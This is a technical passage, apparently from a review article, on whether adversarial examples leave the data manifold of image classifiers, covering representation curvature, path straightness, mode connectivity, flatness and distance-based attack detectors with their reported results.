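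Networks whose curvature increased more between the last two layers, relative to their average curvature, tended to classify more images correctly. In a ResNet-18, this increase grew during training. Kaufman and Azencot suggest that images gather near others of their class in highly curved peaks, which makes the classes easier to separate.

A linear layer can't bend a straight line, but it can make a curve more curved by shrinking some directions more than others. If it shrinks the direction along the curve by a factor of five and leaves the perpendicular direction alone, the curvature rises by a factor of 25. A logit layer that reduces the variation within each class could therefore have a high curvature because the logits change slowly along the data. The decision boundary could then be far away along the manifold even though the manifold is strongly curved.

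The average curvature also depends on the number of normal directions. ResNet-18 has 512 numbers in the layer before the logits and only ten logits, so if the data bend in a few directions, the many extra flat directions in the earlier layer lower its average. This can't be the whole explanation, because untrained networks have the same layer sizes, yet their curvature fell. The scale of a layer's outputs also matters, because multiplying them all by ten divides the curvature by ten.

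The largest uncertainty is which manifold the method measures. CIFAR-10 images are too far apart to measure the local curvature of their manifold, so Kaufman and Azencot made 1,024 close variants of each image. They split each colour channel into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength, and made each variant by dropping a different combination of the ten weakest. If each variant loses the same patterns in all three channels, as the number 1,024 implies, the variants lie in a flat ten-dimensional patch of pixel space. The near-zero curvature of the pixels then follows from how the variants were made. The curvature values in later layers describe how the network bends this small patch of faint detail, which may have little to do with natural changes such as pose or lighting.

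The average curvature isn't enough to judge how much this bending matters for the argument about attacks, because the effect also depends on how far the logits move in a realistic step. With a curvature of 3, the path is nearly straight over a distance of 0.1, where the logits end up 0.015 away from a straight line, but over a distance of 1 they end up 1.5 away.

### Fewer directions of variance

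Other researchers call a representation flat if it varies in few directions, even if it is curved. A circle, for example, is curved but varies in only two directions, while a 20-dimensional disc has no curvature but varies in 20.

*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) uses this second meaning. The method blends the hidden representations of two training images and blends their labels in the same proportions. If the blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, the network has to predict those percentages. An earlier method, mixup, does the same with pixels. On CIFAR-10, Manifold Mixup reduced test error from 4.83% to 2.95% for a version of ResNet-18.

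"Manifold Mixup: Better Representations by Interpolating Hidden States" proves that, in an ideal case with enough hidden dimensions, the loss is lowest when the output is a linear function of the layer where examples are blended. The representations of each class then vary only in directions that don't affect the output. With h numbers in the layer and c classes, there are h − c + 1 such directions. If h = c − 1, there are none, and each class collapses to a single point. But with ten classes and 512 numbers in the layer, there are 503, so the theorem by itself requires little flattening in a wide layer.

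To test the effect in practice, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST and measured the singular values of each class's representations in the first hidden layer. A singular value reflects how much the representations vary along one direction.

| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.73 | 78.67 | 1.52 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 | 2.17 |
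| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 | 2.69 |
| Mixup of pixels | 33.46 | 66.89 | 2.00 |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 1.29 |

Verma and colleagues emphasise the second column, in which Manifold Mixup has by far the lowest value. But the largest singular value also fell, by 39%, while the sum of the others fell by 48%. Much of the change is therefore a general shrinking of the representations, which doesn't reduce the number of directions in which they vary. The ratio in the last column removes this effect, and Manifold Mixup still does better than ordinary training, but only by about 15%.

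Kaufman and Azencot studied the same two methods but measured a different property, on different networks and data, so their results are compatible with the ones above even though they look like the reverse. In a ResNet-50, mixing pixels reduced the curvature by about a factor of ten in most layers, while Manifold Mixup hardly changed it. All the versions they trained still had high curvature at the logits.

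In the ideal case of the theorem, the missing slope would be zero along a class's manifold, because the outputs don't vary within the class. But real networks only approximate this case, and even an exact solution wouldn't constrain the output for images off the manifold. Verma and colleagues therefore claim better robustness only against single-step attacks, and say this differs from moving the decision boundary away in all directions.

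### Paths through natural movies

Researchers can use movies to follow natural images along the manifold without estimating its tangent space. Each frame gives a point in the activation space of a network layer, and the curvature of the path is the average angle between successive frame-to-frame changes. A straight path has a curvature of 0°. Frames placed independently at random would have a curvature of about 120°, because each change tends to partly reverse the one before it.

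Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, applied this measure to a wide range of networks. They used 12 short greyscale films from an experiment on human vision, which had found that people's perception of natural films follows a straighter path than the pixels do. Ordinary image classifiers made the paths more curved than they were in pixel space. Adversarially trained classifiers had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most also had straighter paths than the pixels. These results are for the layer before the logits, but the logits showed similar trends.

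*Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2023) compared ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, using films from the same experiment. The table combines the paper's accuracy figures with the change in angle relative to the pixels, averaged over the 11 values listed for each network. The attack had an L2 budget of only 0.1.

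| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.43% | 52.32% | +4° |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 4/255 | 62.80% | 61.40% | −9° |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 48.29% | 47.01% | −12° |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 3 | 58.50% | 57.81% | −16° |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.25 | 39.40% | 36.01% | −8° |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.5 | 23.75% | 22.21% | −14° |
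| Gaussian noise, level 1 | 10.62% | 10.17% | −20° |

All six networks trained with attacks or noise had straighter paths than the ordinary network on every film. The averages don't show how much the films differed. The ordinary network's angle fell by 59° for a film of leaves and rose by 50° for one of a prairie.

The straightest network in the table is also the least accurate, with or without an attack, so a straight path isn't enough to make a network accurate. Harrington and colleagues found that higher test accuracy doesn't predict straighter paths, and that among comparable networks, the more accurate ones straighten paths less. Accuracy under attack was a better predictor of straightness. Among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, those with straighter paths were more accurate under a version of PGD.

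Robust networks don't always straighten the paths either. VOneNet has fixed filters and random noise at its input, modelled on V1, the first area of the visual cortex. It is reportedly more robust than a standard network, though this needs careful testing because internal noise can make gradient attacks less reliable. Both groups found that the paths became straighter only within this front end and curved again in later layers. When Harrington and colleagues switched off the noise, the curvature in those layers fell but was still higher than at the front end. Networks that resist image corruptions such as blur didn't straighten the paths, while networks trained on Gaussian noise did.

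A reduced sensitivity to fine detail could explain why adversarial and noise training straighten the paths. Suppose a network's representation moves by a steady amount a from frame to frame, and details peculiar to each frame add an independent displacement of length b. The cosine of the angle between successive changes is then about

(a² − b²) / (a² + 2b²)

The angle is 0° if b is zero, 60° if b is half of a, and 90° if they are equal. Training that makes a network ignore fine detail reduces b more than a, which straightens the path. If this explanation is right, straightening and robustness have a common cause, and neither has to cause the other.

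Even a perfectly straight path doesn't settle the argument about attacks, because the angle ignores distance. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the slope ten times as steep and leaves the angle unchanged. Harrington and colleagues came closer to measuring a slope in one test, which recorded how much the probability of the correct label varied between frames on a larger set of videos. It varied less for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one. But they didn't relate this to how far apart the frames were in pixels, and robust networks are less confident in general, which could reduce the variation.

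### Barriers on the way to another image

Instead of following natural frames, one can blend two images and watch the loss along the way. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether images that a network confidently assigns to the same class are connected by a path on which the loss stays low. In their main example, A and C are two photographs of jackfruit, and the network is GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. They constructed the path as follows:

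1. Blend A into C in a straight line and find the point B with the highest loss.
2. Adjust B by gradient descent to lower its loss, moving only at right angles to the line from A to C. Penalties keep the new point, B′, close to B and the change smooth.
3. Join A to B′ and B′ to C with straight lines.
4. If the loss is still too high somewhere, repeat the procedure on that segment.

For two real images, one round usually reduced the loss below 0.001 along the whole path. B and B′ looked almost the same, and the largest change to a pixel was 1–5% of the image's maximum value. Low-loss paths connected all the tested pairs, including pairs of a real image and an adversarial example, although these pairs needed more rounds. So the tested adversarial examples weren't in isolated pockets, at least when a path can pass through unnatural images.

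Such a path leaves the data manifold. Halfway between two photographs, the blend looks like a double exposure, and the adjustment from B to B′ closely resembles an adversarial perturbation, as Vrabel and colleagues note. The paths therefore describe the set of inputs that the network classifies as jackfruit. Vrabel and colleagues also found a low-loss path in an untrained ResNet-18 after two rounds, so connectivity doesn't depend on training, and they conjecture that it is a general property of high-dimensional spaces. Their proof sketch assumes that the outputs in neighbouring small regions are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

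Real and adversarial pairs differed more clearly in the height of the loss barrier along the original straight line. The comparison used 5,000 pairs of real images and 5,000 adversarial pairs, each with a real image and an adversarial example that the network assigned to the same class. The median peak loss was 1.79 for real pairs, which corresponds to a probability of about 17% for the shared class, and 5.99 for adversarial pairs, or about 0.25%. The median rise from the higher-loss end of the line to the peak was 0.47 for real pairs and 5.30 for adversarial pairs.

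This difference may have little to do with the manifold. If a photograph of a revolver is perturbed so that the network labels it "golf ball", and is then blended equally with a photograph of a real golf ball, the perturbation loses half its strength while the revolver remains partly visible. The network may stop labeling the image "golf ball" simply because the attack is weaker. An unaltered photograph of a revolver that the network mislabels "golf ball" might produce the same barrier when blended this way. Comparing attacks with such natural errors would show whether the barrier is specific to attacks.

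Vrabel and colleagues also used the loss along the line to detect attacks. They blended each input with a fixed reference image of the predicted class, recorded the loss curve, and added the input's sorted logits. A nearest-neighbour classifier then decided whether the input was adversarial. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best of five earlier detectors, for attacks on a VGG-16 network.

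| Attack | CIFAR-10: loss curves | Best earlier | CIFAR-100: loss curves | Best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| PGD | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

Carlini–Wagner was the only attack on which the detector beat the earlier ones on both datasets. This attack searches for a small perturbation and drives the network towards a particular wrong class. The detector did worst on FGSM, which only raises the loss for the correct class and produces a less distinct barrier. Vrabel and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, because gradients can't pass through their detector, but they acknowledge that one might defeat it. An attacker could try to lower the loss along the line to the reference image, perhaps using a differentiable substitute for the nearest-neighbour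 step.

### Flatness with respect to the weights

Flatness of the loss with respect to the weights also seems to promise robustness. In a linear layer, a change to the input has the same effect as some change to the weights, so a network whose loss tolerates the second should tolerate the first. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how far this reasoning goes. Their measure of sharpness for one input is

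κ = ‖w‖² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_c(1 − p_c)) · ‖φ‖²

where w holds the weights of the final layer, p₁ to p_c are the predicted probabilities, and φ is the representation that enters that layer. A low κ means that the loss is flat. With two classes, the middle factor is 0.5 for an undecided network and about 0.02 for one that is 99% confident, whether or not the prediction is correct.

Under idealised conditions, they prove that a perturbation of length δ raises the loss by at most

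(L²κ / 2r²) · δ² + (mL⁶ / 24r³) · δ³

Here r is a lower limit on the length of φ, m is the number of weights in the final layer, and L is the largest factor by which the earlier layers can stretch a distance. A flat loss removes the first term but not the second, which grows with the cube of the perturbation. Doubling L makes the second term 64 times as large, so flatness in the final layer can't compensate for earlier layers that amplify small changes. Walter and colleagues describe the guarantee as local and don't intend the bound to be tight.

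Their main experiment multiplies the final layer's weights by a constant, which changes the flatness of the loss without retraining. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, larger weights made the loss flatter around most images. Under a weak attack with an L2 budget of 0.025, the loss stayed close to zero over a longer part of the attack's path and then rose abruptly.

The final layer has no bias terms in their formulas, so scaling its weights only multiplies the logits by a constant. The scaled network has exactly the same adversarial examples and looks flatter only because its softmax confidence is higher. With two classes and a margin of 2, the middle factor of κ is 0.21. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the margin to 20 and reduces that factor to about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which far outweighs the hundredfold increase in ‖w‖².

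Walter and colleagues also tracked κ during a stronger PGD attack with the usual budget of 8/255. It rose to a peak near the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. Walter and colleagues call these flat, confidently misclassified regions the "Uncanny Valley", and adversarial examples often ended up in them. A detector that treated a flat loss as a sign of ordinary data would accept these examples.

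### Measuring the slope along the data

Filling the gap in the argument from linear logits would require measuring how steeply the margin falls along the manifold at natural images. The first quantity to report is the length of the tangent part of the margin's gradient. Dividing the margin by this length predicts the distance to the boundary along the manifold. An on-manifold attack could then check the prediction, since the manifold may curve and the slope may change along the way. The attack's length would have to be in pixel units for comparison with the budget of an ordinary attack.

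In projection experiments by Shamir and colleagues on CIFAR-10, attacks confined to an autoencoder's tangent space had to be 6.2 times as long as ordinary ones. If an ordinary attack on some image needs a length of 0.1, this ratio would put the boundary about 0.62 away along the tangent space, just outside the budget of 0.5. If it needs only 0.05, the boundary would be 0.31 away, within the budget. The ratio alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether small steps along the data are safe.

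Artificial datasets would allow the same measurement without an autoencoder. The program that draws the FONTS letters gives the tangent directions for a fixed letter and typeface, and the Squiggles program could do the same for its curves. Attacks on the Squiggles code rarely caused errors, which suggests that the slope along that manifold is usually small compared with the margin. But on the concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, an attack that stayed on the manifold found errors close to typical points. The premise that small steps along the data are safe is plausible for some tasks and false for others, so the slope has to be measured separately for each kind of data.

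## Detectors that measure distance from natural data

If attacks leave the data manifold, a system could reject them without making its classifier more robust. It would need only a sample of natural images and a way to measure how far a new input lies from them. Researchers have built many detectors on this premise, and the detectors' successes and failures are also evidence about whether attacks leave the manifold.

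### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Building such a detector takes four steps:

1. Choose a space in which to compare inputs, such as the pixels or the activations of a hidden layer.
2. Describe where natural data lie in that space.
3. Give each new input a score that rises with its distance from the natural data.
4. Reject the input if its score is above a threshold.

The threshold can be set from natural data alone. A detector will reject at most 5% of natural inputs on average if its threshold is the 950th-lowest score among 999 natural images that were not used to build it. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) used this rule with 5,000 images, and its detector then rejected 5.58% of another 5,000. The rule works only if later natural inputs come from the same distribution.

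The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers both. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random natural one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

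Suppose four natural images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four attacked ones score 4, 5, 7 and 9. There are 16 ways to pair a natural image with an attacked one, and the attacked image scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 87.5%. A threshold of 3.5 catches every attack but rejects one natural image in four. Raising it to 6.5 avoids rejecting any natural images but misses half the attacks.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% raises about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches.

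### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and that this manifold has a simpler shape in a network's last hidden layer than in pixel space. Let φ(x) be that layer's activations for an input x that the network assigns to class t. Their density score is the average of

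exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

over all training images xᵢ of class t. A training image contributes almost 1 if its activations are close to those of x, and almost nothing if they are several σ away. A low average means that x doesn't look like the class the network gave it.

They distinguished three places where an attack that turns a cat into a "dog" could end up:

- If it is far from the dogs, the density is low and the score detects it.
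- If it is near the dogs but not among them, and also near the decision boundary, the density may look normal, but the network should be uncertain.
- If it is near the dogs and far from the boundary, in a "pocket" of the kind Szegedy and colleagues described, it is very hard to detect.

To catch attacks near the boundary, they added an uncertainty score, which measures how much the network's outputs vary over 50 runs with a random set of neurons switched off each time (a technique called dropout).

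The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The detector had to tell attacked images from both clean images and images with random changes of matching size. Together, the two scores reached an AUROC of 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN. The classifier that combined the scores had trained on examples from the same attacks, and Feinman and colleagues tested no attack designed to evade it.

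The matched noise makes this stronger evidence than a comparison with clean images alone. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM image had a lower density than its noisy counterpart in 70% of cases, where chance would give 50%, and an image from an iterative attack that continued well past the decision boundary did so in 99%. But these densities are based on distances between activations. A successful attack has to change the activations enough to change the label, while harmless noise can leave them almost unchanged. A low density may therefore reflect the attack's effect on the network rather than an unusual position in pixel space.

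The uncertainty score failed on the attack that continued past the boundary. In 96% of cases on CIFAR-10, the network was no more uncertain about the attacked image than about the original.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed another score in 2018, which estimates the dimension of the data around an input. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to its k nearest neighbours in some layer, in increasing order, the estimate is

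LID(x) = −k / (log(r₁/r_k) + log(r₂/r_k) + … + log(r_k/r_k))

The assumption is that the dimension estimate rises off the manifold. Suppose an input on the manifold has neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, which gives an estimate of 2.0. A perpendicular step of length 3 changes the distances to √10, √13 and √18. These are much more alike, as they would be in a high-dimensional space, so the estimate rises to 6.6. Any perpendicular step has this effect, including random noise, so a high estimate in pixel space wouldn't identify an attack.

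The detector also needs attacked images for training. In tests by Yun and colleagues on ImageNet, its AUROC against PGD was 98.09% when the training set included that attack, but only 52.56% when it didn't. If the LID score measured a general property of leaving the manifold, the detector should do better on attacks it wasn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110 classifier, the detector reached 67.98% against PGD even with that attack in the training set. These comparisons didn't include attacks that target the LID score.

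### Mahalanobis distance

A detector that Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018 describes each class as a Gaussian cloud of activations. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives the usual rationale, that adversarial perturbations typically push inputs off the natural data manifold. For activations z, the score is the smallest value over all classes j of

(z − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (z − μⱼ)

where μⱼ is the class mean and Σⱼ its covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. This is a squared distance measured in standard deviations, so a short step in a direction of little variation counts for a lot. Lee and colleagues used one covariance matrix for all classes.

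In a two-dimensional example, class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (10, 0). Both have a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.04 vertically, so each forms a long, thin cloud. The threshold is a score of 5.99, which about 5% of the points in each cloud exceed. The table gives the scores of one natural input and two attacked inputs from class A.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score | Result |
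|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, at (3, 0.1) | 9/4 + 0.01/0.04 = 2.5 | 49/4 + 0.01/0.04 = 12.5 | 2.5 | accepted |
| Attacked, at (1, 1) | 1/4 + 1/0.04 = 25.25 | 81/4 + 1/0.04 = 45.25 | 25.25 | rejected |
| Attacked, at (5.5, 0) | 30.25/4 ≈ 7.56 | 20.25/4 ≈ 5.06 | 5.06 | accepted |

The attacked input at (1, 1) is closer to the mean of A in ordinary distance than the natural input is, but the score rejects it because it is five standard deviations above the cloud. The other attacked input has moved along the cloud into the region of class B, where its position is not unusual. The score therefore detects only attacks that change the activations in directions in which natural data vary little. *GeoDetect* relies on the same idea for CLIP embeddings.

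*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revises this score so that a few bad training examples can't distort the clouds. One version fits each cloud to whichever subset of at least about half the images has the smallest spread. Another ignores individual activations that look wrong and keeps the rest of the image. Both estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class but assume the matrices share some structure. A small classifier then learns to separate natural from attacked inputs by their scores.

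Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the framework with LID and the original Mahalanobis detector, using ResNet activations. They tested FGSM, iterative FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a diffusion-based attack on ImageNet. The framework matched or beat the older detectors in easier cases, such as FGSM on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the original Mahalanobis detector in harder ones, such as Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-100. The experiments on adversarial examples included no adaptive attack.

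They attribute the weaker results to unstable covariance estimates when there are many classes and dimensions. The framework also first compresses the activations with a random projection, which may weaken the results by mixing directions of high and low variance. In the example above, the rejected input is five standard deviations from the cloud vertically, but the same step is only half a standard deviation when projected onto a diagonal line.

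The same framework also detects machine-written text, with an AUROC of 96.9% for GPT-5.4, and hallucinations, with an AUROC of at most 75.1%. When this kind of score separates two groups of inputs, their activations differ, but they can differ for many reasons.

An attacker can also use the gradient of the Mahalanobis score to evade the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a test of this on a related problem, where inputs are changed a great deal but the network's label stays the same. The detector caught these inputs until the attack included the score in its objective. A second detector, fitted to different data, also missed them, so the attacker didn't need to know the detector's exact parameters.

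### Likelihood and reconstruction error

PixelDefend uses a generative model to estimate the probability density of an image and treats images with low density as suspect. This assumes that ordinary images have the highest densities, which is usually false in high dimensions. A noise-free photograph, for example, can have a high density and still be atypical.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues) uses a normalising flow, an invertible network f that maps an image x to a vector z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions. Training makes the vectors of natural images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. With d = 3,072 dimensions, nearly all such draws have a length close to √d ≈ 55.4, although the density is highest at zero. A typicality test therefore measures how far ‖z‖ is from √d.

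That test can miss attacks because it reduces 3,072 numbers to one length. Osada and colleagues split the coordinates into two groups and found that Carlini–Wagner attacks changed the lengths of the two groups in ways that cancelled out.

Their own score starts from the reconstruction error,

R(x) = ‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖

The error would always be zero in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the flow magnifies these rounding errors wherever it is steep. If natural images lie on a thin manifold, the density changes abruptly beside it, so the flow should be steep there and the error should be large.

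To strengthen the effect, they shift z towards the typical length before inverting it. The size of the shift is

λ · ((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)²

with λ = 50 on CIFAR-10. For PGD attacks with a budget of 8/256, the median length of z was 63.87, which gives a shift of about 1.16. A vector of length 56 would move by only about 0.005. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10. A confidence of 10 makes the Carlini–Wagner attack go further past the decision boundary.

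| Score | PGD, 2/256 | PGD, 8/256 | Carlini–Wagner, confidence 0 | Carlini–Wagner, confidence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 23.85% | 0.0% | 98.94% | 5.17% |
| Dropout uncertainty | 74.62% | 25.54% | 89.33% | 80.84% |
| Likelihood (a variant called WAIC) | 41.82% | 73.23% | 47.90% | 46.13% |
| Typicality test | 75.22% | 98.99% | 51.14% | 54.15% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 50.69% | 61.80% | 50.02% | 50.07% |
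| Flow reconstruction error | 91.66% | 94.58% | 96.08% | 95.09% |
| The same with the penalty | 92.23% | 99.93% | 95.00% | 95.21% |

The autoencoder's error is the closest of these measures to a literal distance from the manifold, but it did no better than guessing on three of the four attacks. Shamir and colleagues reported that an autoencoder's error on clean photographs is already larger than the change an attack makes, which could explain this result. An AUROC of 0.0% for low confidence means the network was more confident about every attacked image than about any natural one. Flagging high confidence instead would detect all of these attacks but miss nearly all of the Carlini–Wagner attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

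The flow's reconstruction error is the only basic score that worked on all four attacks, but it measures the flow's numerical stability, which reflects distance from the manifold only indirectly. Osada and colleagues tested images of pure noise, but not photographs with added random noise of the same magnitude as an attack's perturbation. If those photographs also had large errors, the detector would reject many harmless images. They left adaptive attacks to future work, and on-manifold examples were outside the method's scope.

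### Uncertainty from Prior Networks

A softmax output of 50% cat and 50% dog can mean that an image looks equally like both, or that it is unlike anything in the network's training data. A Prior Network separates the two cases by predicting a distribution over possible softmax outputs. It outputs a positive number α_c for each class, and the predicted probability of that class is α_c divided by the sum of the α values for all classes. Both α = (100, 100) and α = (1, 1) predict 50:50, but the first gives a distribution concentrated near that split, while the second makes every split equally likely.

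The detector's score is the mutual information, which equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the possible predictions. The score is about 0.0025 for (100, 100) and 0.19 for (1, 1), so it is high only when the network lacks relevant training data.

In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) trained one such network on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as examples of unfamiliar data. They reasoned that other natural images lie elsewhere on the manifold and attacks lie off it, so the network should be uncertain about both. They trained a second version to be uncertain about FGSM images as well.

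One evaluation of Prior Networks measured the joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the prediction and escape the detector. The detection threshold was set so that this rate equalled the share of natural images rejected. Two iterative attacks reached joint success rates above 90% against both an ordinary network and one with dropout. They reached 80% against a Prior Network trained only on natural images, and at most 15% against one also trained on FGSM images. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on attacks. Uncertainty about unfamiliar natural images did not reliably extend to perturbed images.

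Malinin and Gales also tested an adaptive attack designed to swap the α values of the two likeliest classes, which changes the label but not the mutual information. With a budget of 40, apparently in colour steps out of 255, the attack produced the intended label in nearly 100% of cases on the ordinary network. The rates on the two Prior Networks were 45% and 40%, and their AUROC fell by about ten percentage points.

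They took the difficulty of this attack as a sign that the off-manifold hypothesis is correct. That inference is weak, because an attack can also fail when its gradients are uninformative or its search is too short. They recommended testing with stronger attacks.

### Inconsistency between layers

Yun and colleagues look for attacks by measuring how much the difference between a clean image and an altered version of it grows from each layer of a network to the next. They compare this growth with a limit based on harmless changes. They tested the method on 12 combinations of dataset and network. Attacks exceeded the limit somewhere in the network in 87.51% of cases, compared with 3.57% for crops, flips and random noise.

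At test time the detector has no clean version for comparison, so it checks whether a network's layers agree with one another. Small auxiliary networks learn from natural images to reconstruct each earlier layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. If eₖ is the squared error at layer k, and there are K such layers, the first score is

(log K − entropy of softmax(e)) · log(average of e)

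The first factor is large when most of the error is in one or two layers. To compute a second score, the detector slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the output with the change in the hidden layers. It rescales both scores using natural images and adds their squares, so unusually low values also count as suspicious. The result still measures distance from natural data, but it does so by checking which combinations of early and late activations normally occur together.

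Against attacks that ignored the detector, the combined score reached the following AUROCs:

- on CIFAR-10, 99.85% for FGSM, 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for Square Attack
- on ImageNet, 97.60% for FGSM, 99.99% for PGD and 91.19% for Carlini–Wagner

They then ran adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and counted a defence as successful if the attack failed to change the label or the detector rejected the image. The table gives the share of successful defences among images that the network originally classified correctly, at a false positive rate of 5%. The Orthogonal-PGD attack is designed to keep progress against the classifier from undoing progress against the detector. The last two rows show PGD on a weighted sum of both goals.

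| Attack | Budget | Successful defences |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal-PGD | 0.01 | 75.40% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 8/255 | 33.70% |
| PGD on both goals | 8/255 | 20.72–23.39% |
| The same, on an adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 93.32–93.57% |

A detector with near-perfect AUROCs therefore stopped fewer than a quarter of attacks that took it into account. It still gave some protection, because fooling the classifier conflicted with evading the detector. In 99.8% of 1,000 successful PGD examples, the step that most increased the classification loss pointed partly against the step that most reduced the first score.

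The figure of over 93% isn't directly comparable to the 73.71% robust accuracy of the leading RobustBench entry, because the detector gets credit for images it rejects. Yun and colleagues tried only three weightings of the two goals, and say that stronger attacks on the detector are still needed.

### Projecting inputs back to the manifold

Instead of rejecting a suspicious input, a system can move it back towards the natural data and classify the result, which researchers call purification. The 2017 defence MagNet does this with an autoencoder. Defense-GAN searches for the latent code z whose generated image G(z) is closest to the input x:

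minimise ‖G(z) − x‖²

It then classifies G(z) in place of x. More recent methods add Gaussian noise to the input and let a diffusion model remove it.

Adding noise doesn't by itself remove the attack. In Liu and Wei's experiment, attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 length of 1.08. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per colour value has a total length of about 14, but typically only 0.25 along the attack's own direction, so the attack is still more than four standard deviations long in that direction. The diffusion model has to remove the attack along with the noise, and will do so only if it doesn't treat the attack as part of the image.

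An ideal projector, which maps each image to the nearest natural image, would stop every attack that depends on leaving the manifold. If an attacked image is within ε of the original, its projection is within 2ε of the original, by the same argument as in the bound on adversarial risk. If the classifier still mislabels the projected image, it is wrong about a natural image, so the attack has found an on-manifold error.

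If projection restores the correct label, most of the attack's effect came from the part that the projector removed. This doesn't show that the network is especially fragile off the manifold. Most of an attack's effect on a linear classifier also comes from the attack's off-manifold part, so projection would restore most of that classifier's labels too. A plain blur can also weaken a perturbation, so a test of the premise should compare purification with a blur that removes as much of the attack.

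When a real projector fails to restore the correct label, the cause is just as unclear. The diffusion model in Liu and Wei's experiment moved images much farther from the clean originals than the attack had, so a wrong label could come from that displacement rather than from any surviving part of the attack. Purifying clean images in the same way and counting how many labels change would show how often this happens.

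## Whether detecting attacks is a distribution-shift problem

The detectors described so far compare an input with natural data, so the same detector could catch both attacks and foreign images. Foreign images are natural images of things outside the classifier's classes, such as a giraffe shown to a CIFAR-10 network. Researchers still pursue this idea. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) proposes confidence scoring to detect attacks, foreign images and ordinary misclassifications.

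### Two distributions

Treating attack detection as a distribution-shift problem assumes that natural inputs come from one distribution, P, and attacked inputs from another, Q. Detecting an attack then means testing which of the two an input came from. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that P and Q must differ because the classifier labels attacked inputs correctly less often than it would if they had the same distribution as the training data.

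The argument is sound, but it doesn't provide a way to tell the two apart. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of natural inputs and all attacked ones. The mislabeled inputs then have probability 5% under P and 100% under Q, so a detector that rejected exactly those inputs would catch every attack with a false positive rate of 5%. But the detector would have to identify the classifier's errors, and with two classes, a system that could do this could also correct them by switching the label.

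Grosse and colleagues used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of natural ones. It needs a function k that measures how similar two inputs are:

MMD² = (average k among natural inputs) + (average k among suspicious inputs) − 2 · (average k between the two groups)

MMD² is 0.2 if the average similarity is 0.6 within each batch and 0.5 between the two batches, and it is close to zero if both come from the same distribution. On handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, the test could confidently detect batches of 50 attacked inputs.

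The test can't be used to classify a single input, and it quickly loses power when only part of the batch is attacked. If a share q of the inputs comes from Q and the rest from P, MMD² is q² times its value when all of them come from Q. With one attacked input in a batch of 50, it is 2,500 times smaller. To detect individual attacked inputs, Grosse and colleagues trained classifiers with an extra output for them. These classifiers recognised over 80% of attacked inputs on two of the three datasets.

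### Why a fixed attack is easy to detect

When the defender knows the attack in advance, P and Q are often easy to tell apart. For example, Yun and colleagues' detector caught AutoAttack almost perfectly when the attack was not designed to evade it. This may be because an attack changes many different images in similar ways.

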